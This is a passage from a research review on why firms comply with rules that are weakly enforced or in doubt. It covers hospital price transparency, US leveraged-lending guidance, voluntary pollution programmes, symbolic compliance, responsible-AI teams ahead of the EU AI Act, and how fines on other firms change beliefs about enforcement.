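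Lack of money may explain some of the remaining breaches. Hao, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Price Transparency Compliance Among Hospitals Caring for Disadvantaged Populations*, followed 2,464 hospitals in 2022 and 2023 and found lower compliance among those that served more disadvantaged patients. Kong and Ji doubt that resources were the obstacle, since 82% of hospitals with 30 beds or fewer had posted prices by the end of 2022. But Hao and colleagues used a different test, which required prices to be mostly or completely available in a usable form, and a small hospital may be able to afford a basic file but not a complete one. Hao and colleagues also found that compliant hospitals charged more than the others for six of ten cancer operations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that hospitals withhold prices to hide high ones.

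### What outsiders can check

Some firms complied with each of these rules even though punishment was rare or absent. Compliance was highest where an outsider could easily see whether a firm had acted.

| Rule | Easier to check | Harder to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German privacy policies | Required information: about 50% more topics and 80% more weighted words | Plain language: 4% worse on one index, 0.4% better on the other |
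| New York hiring software | Audit posted: 18 of 391 employers, an unknown number of them exempt | Audit meets the law: at least 17 potential problems at 32 companies |
| US clinical trials | Results reported on time: 40.9% | Quality of the results: not assessed |
| US hospital prices, around the end of 2021 | Any negotiated prices posted: 70.4% | Full compliance: 14.3% |

The German study is the best evidence for this contrast because it measured both duties in the same documents. The hospital evidence is weaker because the two figures come from different researchers, and because full compliance takes more work than partial compliance even when everything is easy to check. In New York, outsiders can see that an audit is missing but not whether the law required one. Outsiders can also check only part of a firm's compliance with many rules that require a document. For example, anyone can see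 whether an AI developer has published a summary of its training data, but few people can tell whether the summary is accurate. A firm can produce the document without changing the practice behind it, which organisation theorists call symbolic compliance.

Researchers face much the same limits as regulators, so they mostly count what is easy to see. Compliance with duties that outsiders cannot observe may be lower than any of these figures, or higher where managers believe in the rule's purpose.

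Making violations easy to see isn't enough to secure compliance either. Trial reporting is the easiest of these duties to check, and DeVito and colleagues run a public website that names every overdue trial, yet sponsors missed most of their deadlines. Hospitals did better in the first year of their rule, before CMS had fined anyone. One difference is that CMS sent hospitals hundreds of warnings, whereas DeVito and colleagues found no sign that the FDA had acted against any sponsor. The work also differs, since a hospital can post one file for all its services, while a sponsor has to prepare results for every trial.

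## Does official guidance without legal force change behaviour?

Hospitals that hid their prices broke the law even when nobody fined them, but a firm that ignores guidance breaks no law by doing so. A regulator that wants to punish the firm has to find another legal ground. One would therefore expect firms to take guidance less seriously than a rule. The best-studied case concerns leveraged lending, or loans to companies that are, or will become, heavily indebted. American banks seem to have largely ignored new guidance on these loans for over a year and then cut back sharply, although the guidance's legal status had not changed.

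### What the agencies asked of banks

Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). In March 2013 they jointly issued *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending*, which replaced a 2001 version. Leveraged lending had grown quickly, and loan contracts often gave lenders little protection. Banks also sell much of this lending to investors, so they can earn fees on a poor loan without bearing most of the loss.

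The agencies asked each bank to define leveraged lending, set a limit on it, test how the loans would fare in a downturn and report on them to management every quarter. The agencies gave only a few numbers, most of them multiples of EBITDA, a company's earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation. Under one common definition, a loan is leveraged if the borrower's total debt exceeds four times EBITDA. Debt above six times EBITDA "raises concerns for most industries". Supervisors would usually be satisfied if the borrower could repay half its total debt within five to seven years.

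A company with an EBITDA of $100 million becomes a leveraged borrower when its debt passes $400 million, and the lending bank can expect questions above $600 million. If the company owes $650 million, it can partly reassure an examiner by showing that it can repay $325 million within seven years, or about $46 million a year.

Banks had several reasons to doubt that the guidance would be enforced. The agencies wrote that it was "not being adopted as a rule". When banks and others complained that the repayment test looked like a fixed limit, the agencies replied that they had meant it as a general guide. They left each bank to define a leveraged loan for itself, and their 2001 guidance had not prevented rapid growth in these loans. A bank that turned down a deal could also expect a less regulated lender to take it. That lost business was probably the main cost of complying, because setting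 up the new procedures took little work for a large bank. The agencies expected about 75 institutions to need some 1,150 hours each.

But banks also had reasons to take the guidance seriously. Weak controls could contribute to a finding of "unsafe-and-unsound" banking, which the agencies do have the legal power to punish. Examiners could also give a poor rating to a loan the borrower had no realistic prospect of paying down. In its covering bulletin, OCC (2013) told bank chief executives that examiners "will be critically evaluating" their controls. Examiners can also privately order a bank to fix a problem. Bloomberg's *Federal Reserve to Drop Some Prior Demands on Banks to Fix Flaws* describes two grades of these orders, "matters requiring attention" and the more urgent "matters requiring immediate attention".

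### Nearly twenty months of waiting

Sooji Kim, Matthew Plosser and João Santos of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York first described how lenders responded to the guidance in *Did the Supervisory Guidance on Leveraged Lending Work?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2016). They used a commercial database of syndicated loans, which several lenders make together, and counted a loan as leveraged if its interest rate was at least 2.5 percentage points above LIBOR, a benchmark for what banks paid to borrow from one another. They compared the largest banks, which a special Federal Reserve committee oversees, with other banks and with nonbank lenders such as private equity firms.

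Leveraged lending peaked around the first quarter of 2013 and then declined, both in dollars and as a share of all term loans to companies. The largest banks cut back most, while nonbanks lent more. The growth at nonbanks suggests that the decline was not simply the result of lower interest rates on loans, which would have left fewer loans above the 2.5-point cut-off and made leveraged lending appear to shrink at every kind of lender.

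The published study, *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018), again finds that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, but it dates the effect later. The guidance had this effect only after supervisors issued important clarifications on 7 November 2014, in a list of answers to frequently asked questions.

The clarifications contained little new. According to the Liberty Street post, the agencies said that the guidance covered the nonbank subsidiaries of banking groups, loans bought from other lenders, and loans that a bank meant to sell. The 2013 text had already covered subsidiaries and affiliates and included a section on purchased loans. Under it, banks were also expected to take the same care over loans they meant to sell as over loans they meant to keep. A bank that had read the original closely would have learned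 more about how determined the agencies were than about what they wanted. The clarifications probably strengthened its belief that the agencies would enforce the guidance, or at least removed an excuse for not following it.

Other signs that the agencies meant to enforce the guidance appeared at about the same time. In September 2014 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Federal Reserve had sent Credit Suisse a warning about its leveraged loans. The agencies also criticised banks' leveraged lending in an annual review of large shared loans, which they published on the same day as the clarifications. The warning, the review and the clarifications came too close together for their timing to show which of them changed the banks' behaviour.

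Calem, Correa and Lee (2017), in *Prudential policies and their impact on credit in the United States*, found the same delay in different data, the bank supervisors' register of large shared loans. They found no effect on loans to borrowers with poor credit ratings until the clarifications. Over the next four quarters, these loans' share of the syndicated credit that banks originated was about 27 percentage points below its average since the financial crisis. This figure measures the mix of banks' lending, not banks' share of the market. Falling oil prices also made lending to some risky companies less attractive in 2015, which may account for part of the drop.

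The two studies disagree about which banks responded. Calem and colleagues found that banks reacted similarly whether or not they took the 2015 stress tests, and whether they were American or foreign. Kim and colleagues found the effect mainly at the largest banks. The two comparisons divide the industry differently, because the stress tests covered many banks outside the most closely supervised group, and that group included several foreign banks. Even so, the disagreement weakens the case that banks responded because they were closely supervised.

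### Loans that moved to other lenders

Kim and colleagues also found that leveraged lending moved to nonbanks, which then borrowed more from banks, possibly to fund these loans. They did not find that nonbanks lent on laxer terms than banks had.

Some of the risk therefore returned to the banks in a different form. Suppose a nonbank makes a $100 million loan with $60 million borrowed from a bank and $40 million from its own investors. If the nonbank has no other assets, its investors bear the first $40 million of losses and the bank bears the rest, so a $70 million loss on the loan would cost the bank $30 million. The bank is safer than if it had made and kept the whole loan, but less safe than its reduced leveraged lending suggests.

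The guidance probably helped if the agencies wanted to protect banks from losses on individual loans. If they also wanted companies to borrow less, the shift of lending to nonbanks defeated part of the purpose. According to American Banker's *6 policy responses to leveraged lending fears*, by 2019 regulators attributed most of the heightened risk to nonbanks, and it was unclear which agency should deal with it.

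### The guidance after 2017

In 2017 Senator Pat Toomey asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, whether the leveraged lending guidance was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. This law requires agencies to send their rules to Congress, which has a limited time to overturn them by a fast procedure. On 19 October the GAO concluded that the guidance was a rule. American Banker's *GAO ruling puts leveraged lending guidance in GOP crosshairs* reports that the GAO classed it as a general statement of policy, which the act covers even without formal rulemaking.

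The finding did not make the guidance binding. If anything, it gave banks another reason to doubt the guidance, because under the act a rule cannot take effect until the agency has sent it to Congress, as Kramer Levin's *What's Next for the Leveraged Lending Guidance* pointed out. Bank regulators had rarely submitted guidance to Congress, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *GAO Determines Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance Is a Rule* (2017), so much of their past guidance on other subjects was open to the same challenge.

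Officials then played down the guidance. In February 2018 Joseph Otting, the head of the OCC, said that banks could make the leveraged loans they wanted as long as they stayed safe and sound. That September the agencies jointly stated that guidance lacks the force of law and that they do not take enforcement action based on it. They wrote this position into their regulations in 2021.

Banks' reactions to these statements would be a good test of whether they had been responding to the guidance or to the people enforcing it, but there is little evidence of how they reacted. Otting said in 2018 that banks had "really kind of stayed on the rails", but this was only his impression, and he had an interest in saying so because he had just loosened the constraint. If he was right, banks may have kept their limits because examiners could still criticise a risky loan on general safety grounds. They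 may also have found that nonbanks had already taken the riskiest business.

On 5 December 2025 the OCC and the FDIC withdrew both the guidance and the clarifications. The agencies called them "overly restrictive", blamed them for pushing lending to nonbanks and conceded that the guidance had never been sent to Congress (OCC and FDIC, 2025). They promised to consult the public before issuing any more guidance on the subject. The research also found that lending moved to nonbanks, but the agencies' account doesn't establish how much of nonbanks' later growth the guidance caused. According to Banking Dive, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also cited the growth of private lending as a sign that regulators overburdened banks, while Martin Gruenberg, a former head of the FDIC, noted that some of these lenders are highly indebted and closely tied to banks.

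White & Case's *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance* reported that month that the Federal Reserve had not joined the withdrawal. The Federal Reserve's version of the guidance therefore remained in place for the banks it supervises, but its supervision has since weakened. In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Federal Reserve planned to drop private warnings that concerned procedures more than immediate financial risks, and to issue fewer such warnings.

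### Agency threats

Some lawyers think regulators should sometimes prefer this kind of pressure to formal rules. Tim Wu's *Agency Threats* (2011) defends using warning letters, speeches and private meetings to tell an industry what will happen if it doesn't change. His argument applies mainly to industries with a new technology or business model. The regulator knows little about these industries, and a formal rule may take years to write and be hard to undo if it proves wrong. Doing nothing can let a harmful practice become established. A threat is quick to make and easy to revise, and the regulator can replace it with a rule once the facts are clearer. Wu finds informal methods much harder to justify in mature industries.

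By that standard, the leveraged-lending guidance is a doubtful case. The market was growing fast, but bank supervisors had published guidance on it since 2001, so they had ample time to write a rule.

The main objection is that threats escape legal review. Jerry Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, argues that they let an agency get what it wants without the public consultation and court scrutiny that a rule would face. American courts generally review an agency's final decisions, and a firm that gives in to a threat has no final decision to challenge. To contest a private warning, a bank would also have to sue the agency that regularly examines it. Congress had no formal chance to consider the leveraged-lending guidance when it was issued, because the agencies did not submit it. Its chance to repeal the guidance came only with the GAO's opinion, more than four years later.

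Wu could reply that a cautious regulator limited to formal rules might issue none, or bad ones. But the flexibility he values also lets a new official cancel a threat in a speech, as Otting largely did. A firm will consider that when deciding whether to make a costly, irreversible investment, so threats should work best on behaviour that a firm can quickly change and reverse, such as which loans it makes this quarter.

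### Two voluntary programmes

Voluntary programmes have even less legal force than guidance. Two that covered American chemical companies in the same years seem to have had different results.

In 1991 the EPA invited companies to join the 33/50 programme, named after its goals of cutting releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined. National releases reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. But the EPA measured progress by national releases since 1988, so it counted three years of cuts from before the programme began and cuts by companies that never joined. Laws were also already phasing out two of the chemicals because they damage the ozone layer.

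Robert Innes and Abdoul Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, tried to isolate the programme's own effect. They found that joining lowered pollution and that regulators afterwards inspected participants less often. Companies seem to have joined partly because they expected fewer inspections. However, Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007), in *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?*, concluded that the decline in emissions mostly continued an earlier trend.

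The chemical industry's trade association adopted the second programme, Responsible Care, in the late 1980s, after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members had to commit to codes of good practice, but in the early years the association required no outside audits and set no explicit penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) examined toxic releases from some 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996. It found that the industry as a whole became cleaner, but members improved more slowly than non-members. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

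The threat of later regulation can't easily explain this difference, because it applied to both. Congress had ordered the EPA in 1990 to write standards for 189 hazardous air pollutants, and the chemical industry had feared new laws since Bhopal. Inspections are a better explanation, because a company that joined 33/50 could expect a benefit its competitors would not share.

Suppose a new law would cost each of 100 companies 20. A company can spend 3 on cleaner production, which makes the law one percentage point less likely. This saves the industry an expected 20 but the company only 0.2, so the company does nothing and hopes that others will act. If cleaner production also leads the regulator to inspect the company less, saving it another 4, the investment becomes profitable. Firms that could prevent a rule by disclosing information are also tempted to leave it to others.

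The comparison is only suggestive, because researchers measured the two programmes differently and some large companies belonged to both. Fewer inspections may have been a result of lower pollution as well as a reward for joining.

### Supervision, numbers and escape routes

Continuing supervision is the best-supported explanation for why guidance without legal force changes behaviour. Examiners return to a large bank whether or not a document is legally binding, and they can create many small difficulties for it. The banks' delay suggests that they paid more attention to the examiners than to the text. Responsible Care had no equivalent of these examiners during the years King and Lenox studied.

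Clear numbers probably help too, but they weren't enough on their own. The six-times figure was published in March 2013, and banks did not change their lending much until late 2014. A number gives examiners something definite to cite and shows each bank that its rivals face the same demand, but it has little effect if no examiner cites it. The 33/50 targets are weak evidence on whether numbers help, because they applied to national totals and each company chose its own contribution.

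A regulator also needs to know whether the activity will move beyond its supervision. Indebted companies could borrow from lenders that the agencies did not supervise, so a change in banks' behaviour was a poor guide to the total amount of risky lending. A chemical company can't shift its pollution to an unsupervised rival as easily, although it may replace a listed chemical with an unlisted one. The OCC and the FDIC have now removed the numerical thresholds, but their examiners will still review how banks make leveraged loans. If banks under these two agencies start lending above six times EBITDA while those under the Federal Reserve do not, the thresholds mattered more than the 2013 experience suggests.

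## How do organisations absorb a rule they doubt?

People in a large company hold different beliefs about enforcement, whereas the model of preparing and waiting assumes that a firm acts on one. The lawyers may think that a rule will probably survive while the engineers expect it to disappear. The two groups also stand to lose different things. The lawyers will have to explain why they gave no warning if a regulator fines the company, while the engineers will have wasted months of work if the company prepares for a rule that never arrives.

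Suppose again that preparing costs €10 million and catching up later costs €20 million, so that a firm should prepare if it puts the chance of enforcement above 0.5. The head of legal puts it at 0.7 and the head of engineering at 0.2. Writing a policy and appointing a compliance officer costs €200,000, which the legal department can pay by itself. The other €9.8 million is for engineering work, which is up to the head of engineering. The company therefore ends up with the policy and the officer but not the engineering work. A firm acting on a single estimate would do either all of the preparation or none of it. An outsider might suspect the company of deception, even though nobody there planned any.

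Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) asked why some firms carry out a policy while others under the same outside pressure adopt it without carrying it out, and argued that the reasons are partly internal. From interviews about 17 multinational companies, they concluded that some managers faked compliance because outsiders couldn't see what the company did, while others muddled through because they disagreed about what outsiders wanted.

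*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, found similar divisions in companies that build AI systems. Product managers and compliance staff often felt unable to turn governance goals into something engineers could build. Engineers often lacked the training to explain their test results to anyone else.

Outside advisers have their own beliefs and interests. Lauren Edelman, Steven Abraham and Howard Erlanger found in *Professional Construction of Law* (1992) that American journals for lawyers and personnel managers greatly exaggerated the threat of lawsuits over unfair dismissal. Both professions stood to gain, since employers who fear lawsuits need more of their help. A firm that relies on such advice may overestimate the risk of enforcement even if the rule has been poorly enforced.

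### Structures adopted for show

Economists usually assume that firms obey rules to earn rewards or avoid sanctions. The sociologists Scott and Davis call this the regulatory view of institutions. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued instead that organisations adopt many offices, job titles and procedures because the people around them think a proper organisation has these things. A school or hospital with the expected structure looks legitimate, which helps it attract money and staff whether or not the structure improves its work.

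An organisation's formal structure sometimes gets in the way of its work. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations cope by keeping the two separate. Such organisations adopt the structure, keep its goals vague, discourage close inspection and trust their professionals to act in good faith. Sociologists call this decoupling. It is also called symbolic compliance when a rule requires the structure.

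A firm can benefit from such a structure whether or not a regulator punishes anyone. If a privacy officer costs a firm €100,000 a year and reassures customers whose business is worth more than that, the firm will appoint one even if it puts the chance of enforcement at zero. The appointment is therefore weak evidence of whether the firm expects enforcement, and even weaker evidence of how it treats personal data.

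### Oliver's five responses

In Meyer and Rowan's account, organisations go along with what others expect, at least on the surface. Christine Oliver objected in *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991) that organisations often resist. She listed five responses, from the most passive to the most active, and ten conditions that should make each more or less likely. The table gives the main ones.

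| Response | What the organisation does | When Oliver expects it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acquiesce | Obeys out of habit, copies others or decides to comply | Obeying brings legitimacy or saves money, enforcement is strict, and most others already obey |
| Compromise | Balances conflicting demands, meets the minimum or bargains | Several bodies want different things, and the organisation depends on them |
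| Avoid | Hides breaches, shields its work from inspection or moves out of the rule's reach | The rule takes away much of its freedom, and enforcement is moderate |
| Defy | Ignores, contests or attacks the rule | It gains little by obeying, depends little on the rule-maker and faces weak enforcement |
| Manipulate | Wins over its critics, lobbies or tries to control the rule-maker | Much the same conditions as for defiance |

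Two of her conditions should have opposite effects when an organisation doubts a rule. Weak legal coercion should encourage defiance and lobbying. Uncertainty about the future should discourage both, because an organisation that can't tell what is coming tries to make its surroundings more predictable by complying, bargaining or shielding itself. A firm that is sure nobody will enforce a rule should therefore behave differently from one that doesn't know. In the model of preparing and waiting, by contrast, firms that put the probability of enforcement at 0.1 and 0.4 would both wait.

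In the late 2010s, American carmakers faced a rule whose enforcement was in doubt. *Hedging*, by Marcus and Malen, describes how two federal agencies had set limits on cars' carbon dioxide emissions that would tighten in phases from 2017. The limits would reach the equivalent of 54.5 miles per gallon by 2025, subject to a review in 2018. The Trump administration then tried to rescind the limits and to end California's right to set its own. Fourteen other states had adopted rules much like California's or planned to.

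Carmakers responded in most of the ways Oliver lists:

- Ford had already made its best-selling pickup lighter by giving it an aluminium body, which is a step towards compliance.
- In July 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW compromised. They agreed with California on limits looser than the original federal ones but stricter than those the administration had proposed.
- A carmaker could avoid part of the burden by selling more vehicles that counted as light trucks, which faced looser limits.
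- General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler chose to contest the rules. Later in 2019 they sided with the administration in a court case over California's powers.
- The industry's lobbyists had asked the new administration in 2017 to reopen the review, which in Oliver's terms is manipulation.

Oliver's scheme is better at classifying responses than at predicting which firm will choose which. Its conditions explain the compromise well, since Washington and California wanted different things, carmakers depended on Californian buyers, and nobody knew who would win the next election. But they don't explain why General Motors went to court while Ford made a deal, because both firms faced the same governments and the same election.

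### Stonewalling and opportunism at the same time

Alfred Marcus has used a simpler division since the 1980s. Stonewalling firms use publicity, lawsuits and administrative procedure to hold off change. Opportunistic firms embrace a rule for what they can gain, such as a better image, a subsidy or the exclusion of a competitor. Other firms do neither and drift, often because their managers can't agree on a response in time.

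Marcus and Malen argue that most firms combine stonewalling with opportunism, which they call hedging. Toyota brought more SUVs to the US market while pledging a far-reaching move to hybrid and electric cars. ExxonMobil publicised its work on fuel from algae but stayed committed to oil and gas. 3M polluted land and water around its home cities in Minnesota and also ran a pollution-prevention programme that many chemical companies copied.

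In their view, managers hedge because they can't work out the odds when legislators amend laws, courts reinterpret them, and a large company faces dozens of rules from different governments at once. Managers then try to limit their losses, and office politics and imitation of rivals influence their decisions more. But a firm that calculated carefully could also choose to hedge, because a small early investment that greatly reduces the cost of catching up can be cheaper on average than either preparing fully or doing nothing. Hedging therefore doesn't show whether a firm has given up on calculating.

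Marcus and Malen support the theory with company histories, but hedging covers so many combinations of behaviour that it is hard to think of a company that would contradict it. They also make a more specific claim that planning horizons matter. Oil companies plan thirty or forty years ahead and carmakers no more than ten, and the carmakers did more to prepare for stricter climate rules. But the carmakers were also under more direct regulation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of planning horizons.

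### When firms' procedures come to define the law

A vague rule gives firms another reason to act before anyone enforces it. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade employers to discriminate but didn't spell out what they had to do. Edelman traced the effects in studies from the 1990s onwards. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices, anti-discrimination policies and internal grievance procedures. Lawyers and personnel managers recommended these as protection against lawsuits, and other employers copied them. Judges gradually came to treat such procedures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers a defence against some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the complaints procedure.

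Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the content of the law comes partly from the organisations it regulates. It makes paperwork attractive to a firm that doubts a rule. Suppose writing policies costs €1 million, and the firm thinks there is a 40% chance that courts or regulators will accept them as compliance if the rule survives. If they don't, the firm has to catch up for €20 million. With *q* as the chance that the rule is enforced, the expected cost of the paperwork strategy is

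1 + *q* × 0.6 × 20 = 1 + 12*q*.

That is less than the cost of waiting (20*q*) if *q* is above 0.125, and less than the cost of preparing fully (10) if *q* is below 0.75. Symbolic compliance is therefore the cheapest choice when *q* is between 0.125 and 0.75, which is most of the range. Acceptance also probably becomes more likely as more firms adopt the same policies, so each firm that writes one makes the strategy safer for the rest.

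The legal scholar Ari Waldman later observed the same pattern in privacy law, and Deng and colleagues suspect it is emerging in AI companies. Edelman's evidence comes from courts that heard complaints from individual employees and had few ways of looking inside a workplace. A regulator that can test a product directly needs to rely less on the company's procedures. Edelman also recognised that an office set up for show can become a genuine one, because the people hired to run it may believe in its purpose and press for change.

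In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished between policies that organisations don't carry out and policies they carry out without achieving the intended purpose. A company that announces that a committee must review every new product fails in the first way if the committee never meets, and in the second if the committee meets every month and completes every form but can't delay a launch. German firms that made their privacy policies longer but no clearer may have done something similar.

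Bromley and Powell argued that the second problem was becoming more common because outsiders now demand more evidence that organisations do what they promise. An inspector who counts meetings will catch the idle committee but not the powerless one. The powerless committee may also waste more effort, since it takes up its members' time and still changes nothing. A firm that doubts enforcement has little reason to hold the meetings, so weak enforcement should lead to more idle committees. Enforcement based only on records should lead to more powerless ones.

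### Which promises firms keep

Some firms follow through on symbolic commitments. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The EPA offered lower penalties to facilities that found, reported and corrected their own violations, and some facilities committed to policing their own compliance. Short and Toffel examined whether these facilities then complied better.

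Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep it.

Short and Toffel's explanation is that regulators can either strengthen or undermine managers' sense that they ought to comply. A manager who makes a promise to escape a penalty may see it only as a way to get leniency and forget it once the danger has passed. But facilities choose whether to make the promise, and those that do so under threat may have more problems to hide or be less able to fix them, so a study of this kind can't fully separate the effect of the threat from differences between the facilities.

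*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a companion study by Toffel and Short, found that facilities that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. Regulators also scrutinised these facilities less. The evidence was strong only for facilities with clean records, and there was none for those with poor records. Toxic releases are a better test of self-policing than paperwork, because a facility that only pretended to police itself would have no reason to have fewer accidents.

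If close observation helps firms keep their promises, regulators who relax it as a reward may make those promises less reliable. With poor performers, Marcus and Malen describe a vicious cycle in which close supervision pushes firms into mechanical rule-following, leaves them less room to find better solutions and so keeps their performance poor. Economists who use a watch list to explain Harrington's puzzle assume the opposite, that pressure on past violators brings them back into line. Short and Toffel don't settle this disagreement, since they show only that poor compliers' promises are unreliable. They conclude that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement.

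### Reputation and duty

The survey of US firms by Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan suggested that many managers also comply without knowing much about penalties. Yet 63% of the firms said they had taken some action, such as checking their own procedures, after hearing of a penalty against another firm. The researchers found that firms also complied to protect their reputations and out of a sense of duty. News of a penalty mainly reminded them to check their routines and reassured them that they were not foolish to comply while others cheated.

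This evidence is biased, because managers speaking by telephone would rather talk about duty than fear. The firms also worked under environmental laws that were decades old. Past enforcement may have created the habits that managers now describe as normal business practice. If so, such habits would form more slowly under a new rule.

Reassuring compliant firms that their competitors will have to comply too is particularly hard with a doubted rule, because no one is penalised before the enforcement date. Managers may also feel less duty to follow a rule that legislators are openly considering repealing. Concern for reputation depends less on the regulator, but it encourages compliance only on matters that customers or neighbours can see and care about. For example, a factory's neighbours notice smoke, but few of a software company's customers read its technical documentation.

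### Responsible-AI teams before enforcement

The most direct evidence that an expected rule changes a company's internal organisation comes from the AI industry. Deng and colleagues reviewed studies published between 2018 and August 2025 on responsible AI, the industry's term for how companies handle fairness, privacy, safety and similar concerns. Early studies described improvised work by a few committed individuals, some of whom discovered biased results by chance. Studies since 2023 more often describe specialised jobs, regular fairness tests, review boards and compulsory checklists.

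Expected regulation seems to have helped staff argue for money or people for this work. They told their managers that the law would soon require it, and cited the EU AI Act before it could be enforced. The argument worked best in companies that already had strong legal and compliance departments. Some practitioners worked with experts involved in drafting the Act so that their tools would match its requirements. European practitioners were consistently more aware of these issues than others, and often credited EU law, especially the GDPR.

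A small team makes sense for a firm that doubts the rule, because the team can find out what full compliance would involve and the firm can dissolve it if the rule disappears. Doubt should delay retraining a model or cancelling a product much more than it delays setting up a team, and the review contains signs of this. More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies gave responsible-AI work lower priority than building and launching products. In fields such as finance and recruitment, where older laws already applied, companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do it. Practitioners in several studies feared that their work was turning into box-ticking.

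The evidence for the effect of expected regulation is thinner than the number of studies suggests. Deng and colleagues cite only 11 of the 161 studies in their review when they describe this effect, and some of those concern laws already in force. Most of the studies (106) used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are a good way to learn how people argue inside a company. But staff who use the threat of regulation to win a budget have a reason to exaggerate it, and their success doesn't show what the executives who approved the budget believed. None of the studies measured beliefs about enforcement as Braithwaite and Makkai did with nursing homes.

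It is also hard to tell how much of the growth in teams the expected rules caused, because customers were asking for more transparent systems over the same years and scandals had made companies worry about their reputations. The contrast between Europe and elsewhere is only a rough guide to the rules' effect, since the reviewed studies also attribute some of the difference to national culture.

Interviews also cannot establish whether the teams made AI systems safer or fairer. A company with a review board may release the same products it would have released without one. To find out, researchers would have to track the products, for example by counting how often a board's objections changed or stopped a launch, and compare them with products from companies that had no board.

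The review is least informative about the companies that build the most powerful models. Most of the studies concern older kinds of AI, such as software that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan. Deng and colleagues do not assume that these findings carry over to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where competition is faster and the stakes are higher. They call for research inside those companies. They stopped collecting studies in August 2025, the month the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

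## What makes firms revise their beliefs about enforcement?

Until a regulator acts, a company's lawyers and engineers have little evidence about whether the regulator will enforce a rule, and they can disagree. Both groups get the same new information when the regulator fines another company, relaxes enforcement or postpones a deadline. Researchers have measured how firms reacted to some of these events, mostly under rules that were already several years old.

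### Fines on other firms

Shimshack and Ward (2005) give the best-known estimate in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*. They followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills, which must report their water pollution every month. Between 1988 and 1996, regulators recorded 423 violations but issued only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000. In the year after a regulator fined one mill, the chance of a violation fell by about 64% on average across all the mills in the state. The fined mill improved only slightly more than the others.

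The 64% fall in violations was small in absolute terms because few mills broke their limits. About 2% did in an average month, so a state with 20 mills would have about five violations a year, and the fall would prevent three of them.

Shimshack and Ward estimated the effect of fines by comparing each mill's record after a fine in its state with its record at other times, adjusting for the season, the year, past emissions and recent inspections. Inspectors tend to visit mills they already suspect, which can make inspections look as if they cause violations. To correct for this, Shimshack and Ward used the rate at which the same regulator inspected other mills that month.

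Shimshack and Ward made no such correction for fines. A regulator may fine a mill after an unusually bad spell, when violations might have fallen anyway. They reply that bad spells lasted no more than about three months, whereas fines came more than five months after the violation on average. This reasonably answers the concern for the fined mill, but a state may also have become stricter in several ways at once, with the fine only the most visible. Only eight authorities issued the 24 fines, so a few unusual cases could strongly influence the result.

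The estimated effect shrank to 27% in the second year, and that figure could be due to chance. Formal orders and notices that carried no fine had no detectable effect.

A simple calculation shows how one fine could change many firms' beliefs about enforcement. Suppose a mill thinks its regulator is equally likely to be strict, fining one violation in five, or lax, fining one in fifty. It then expects a fine for 11% of violations. If it sees a violation fined, it raises its estimate of the chance that the regulator is strict from 50% to 91%, because a strict regulator is ten times as likely to fine a violation. It now expects a fine for about 18% of violations. An unpunished violation changes its view much less, because even a strict regulator lets most violations pass. It would take about eleven unpunished violations to cancel out the effect of one fine.

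The mills had no reason to doubt that the Clean Water Act would stay in force, so a firm that mainly expects a new rule to be repealed should react less to a first fine than the mills did.

### Inspections announced in advance

Regulators can also influence beliefs before they punish anyone. Between 2004 and 2011 the Financial Reporting Review Panel, which checked British companies' accounts, announced each year which industries it would focus on. *Proactive financial reporting enforcement and shareholder wealth* (Christensen, Liu and Maffett, 2020) found that a fourfold increase in the likelihood of a review reduced the value of a company's shares by 1.3% on average.

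Companies in the chosen industries also changed their reports. *Increased Enforcement Can Drive Down Stock Values*, a Chicago Booth Review article on a draft of the study, reports that their financial statements became about 610 words longer than those of other companies and that their audit fees rose by $32,000, or just over 4%. Their shares also became about 5% easier to trade, which suggests that investors found the extra information useful. In another draft, which Chicago Booth Review (2017) covers, the effects were in the same direction but differed in size, with audit fees rising 8% and share prices falling nearly 2%.

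Share prices fell within eight trading days of the announcement, so investors were reacting to the prospect of reviews rather than to anything the panel had found. But the researchers measured the fall against industries the panel had not chosen, where companies had just learned they were safer than before, so part of the difference may be relief among those companies. That relief is also the main drawback of announcing priorities, since the regulator tells everyone else they can relax for a year.

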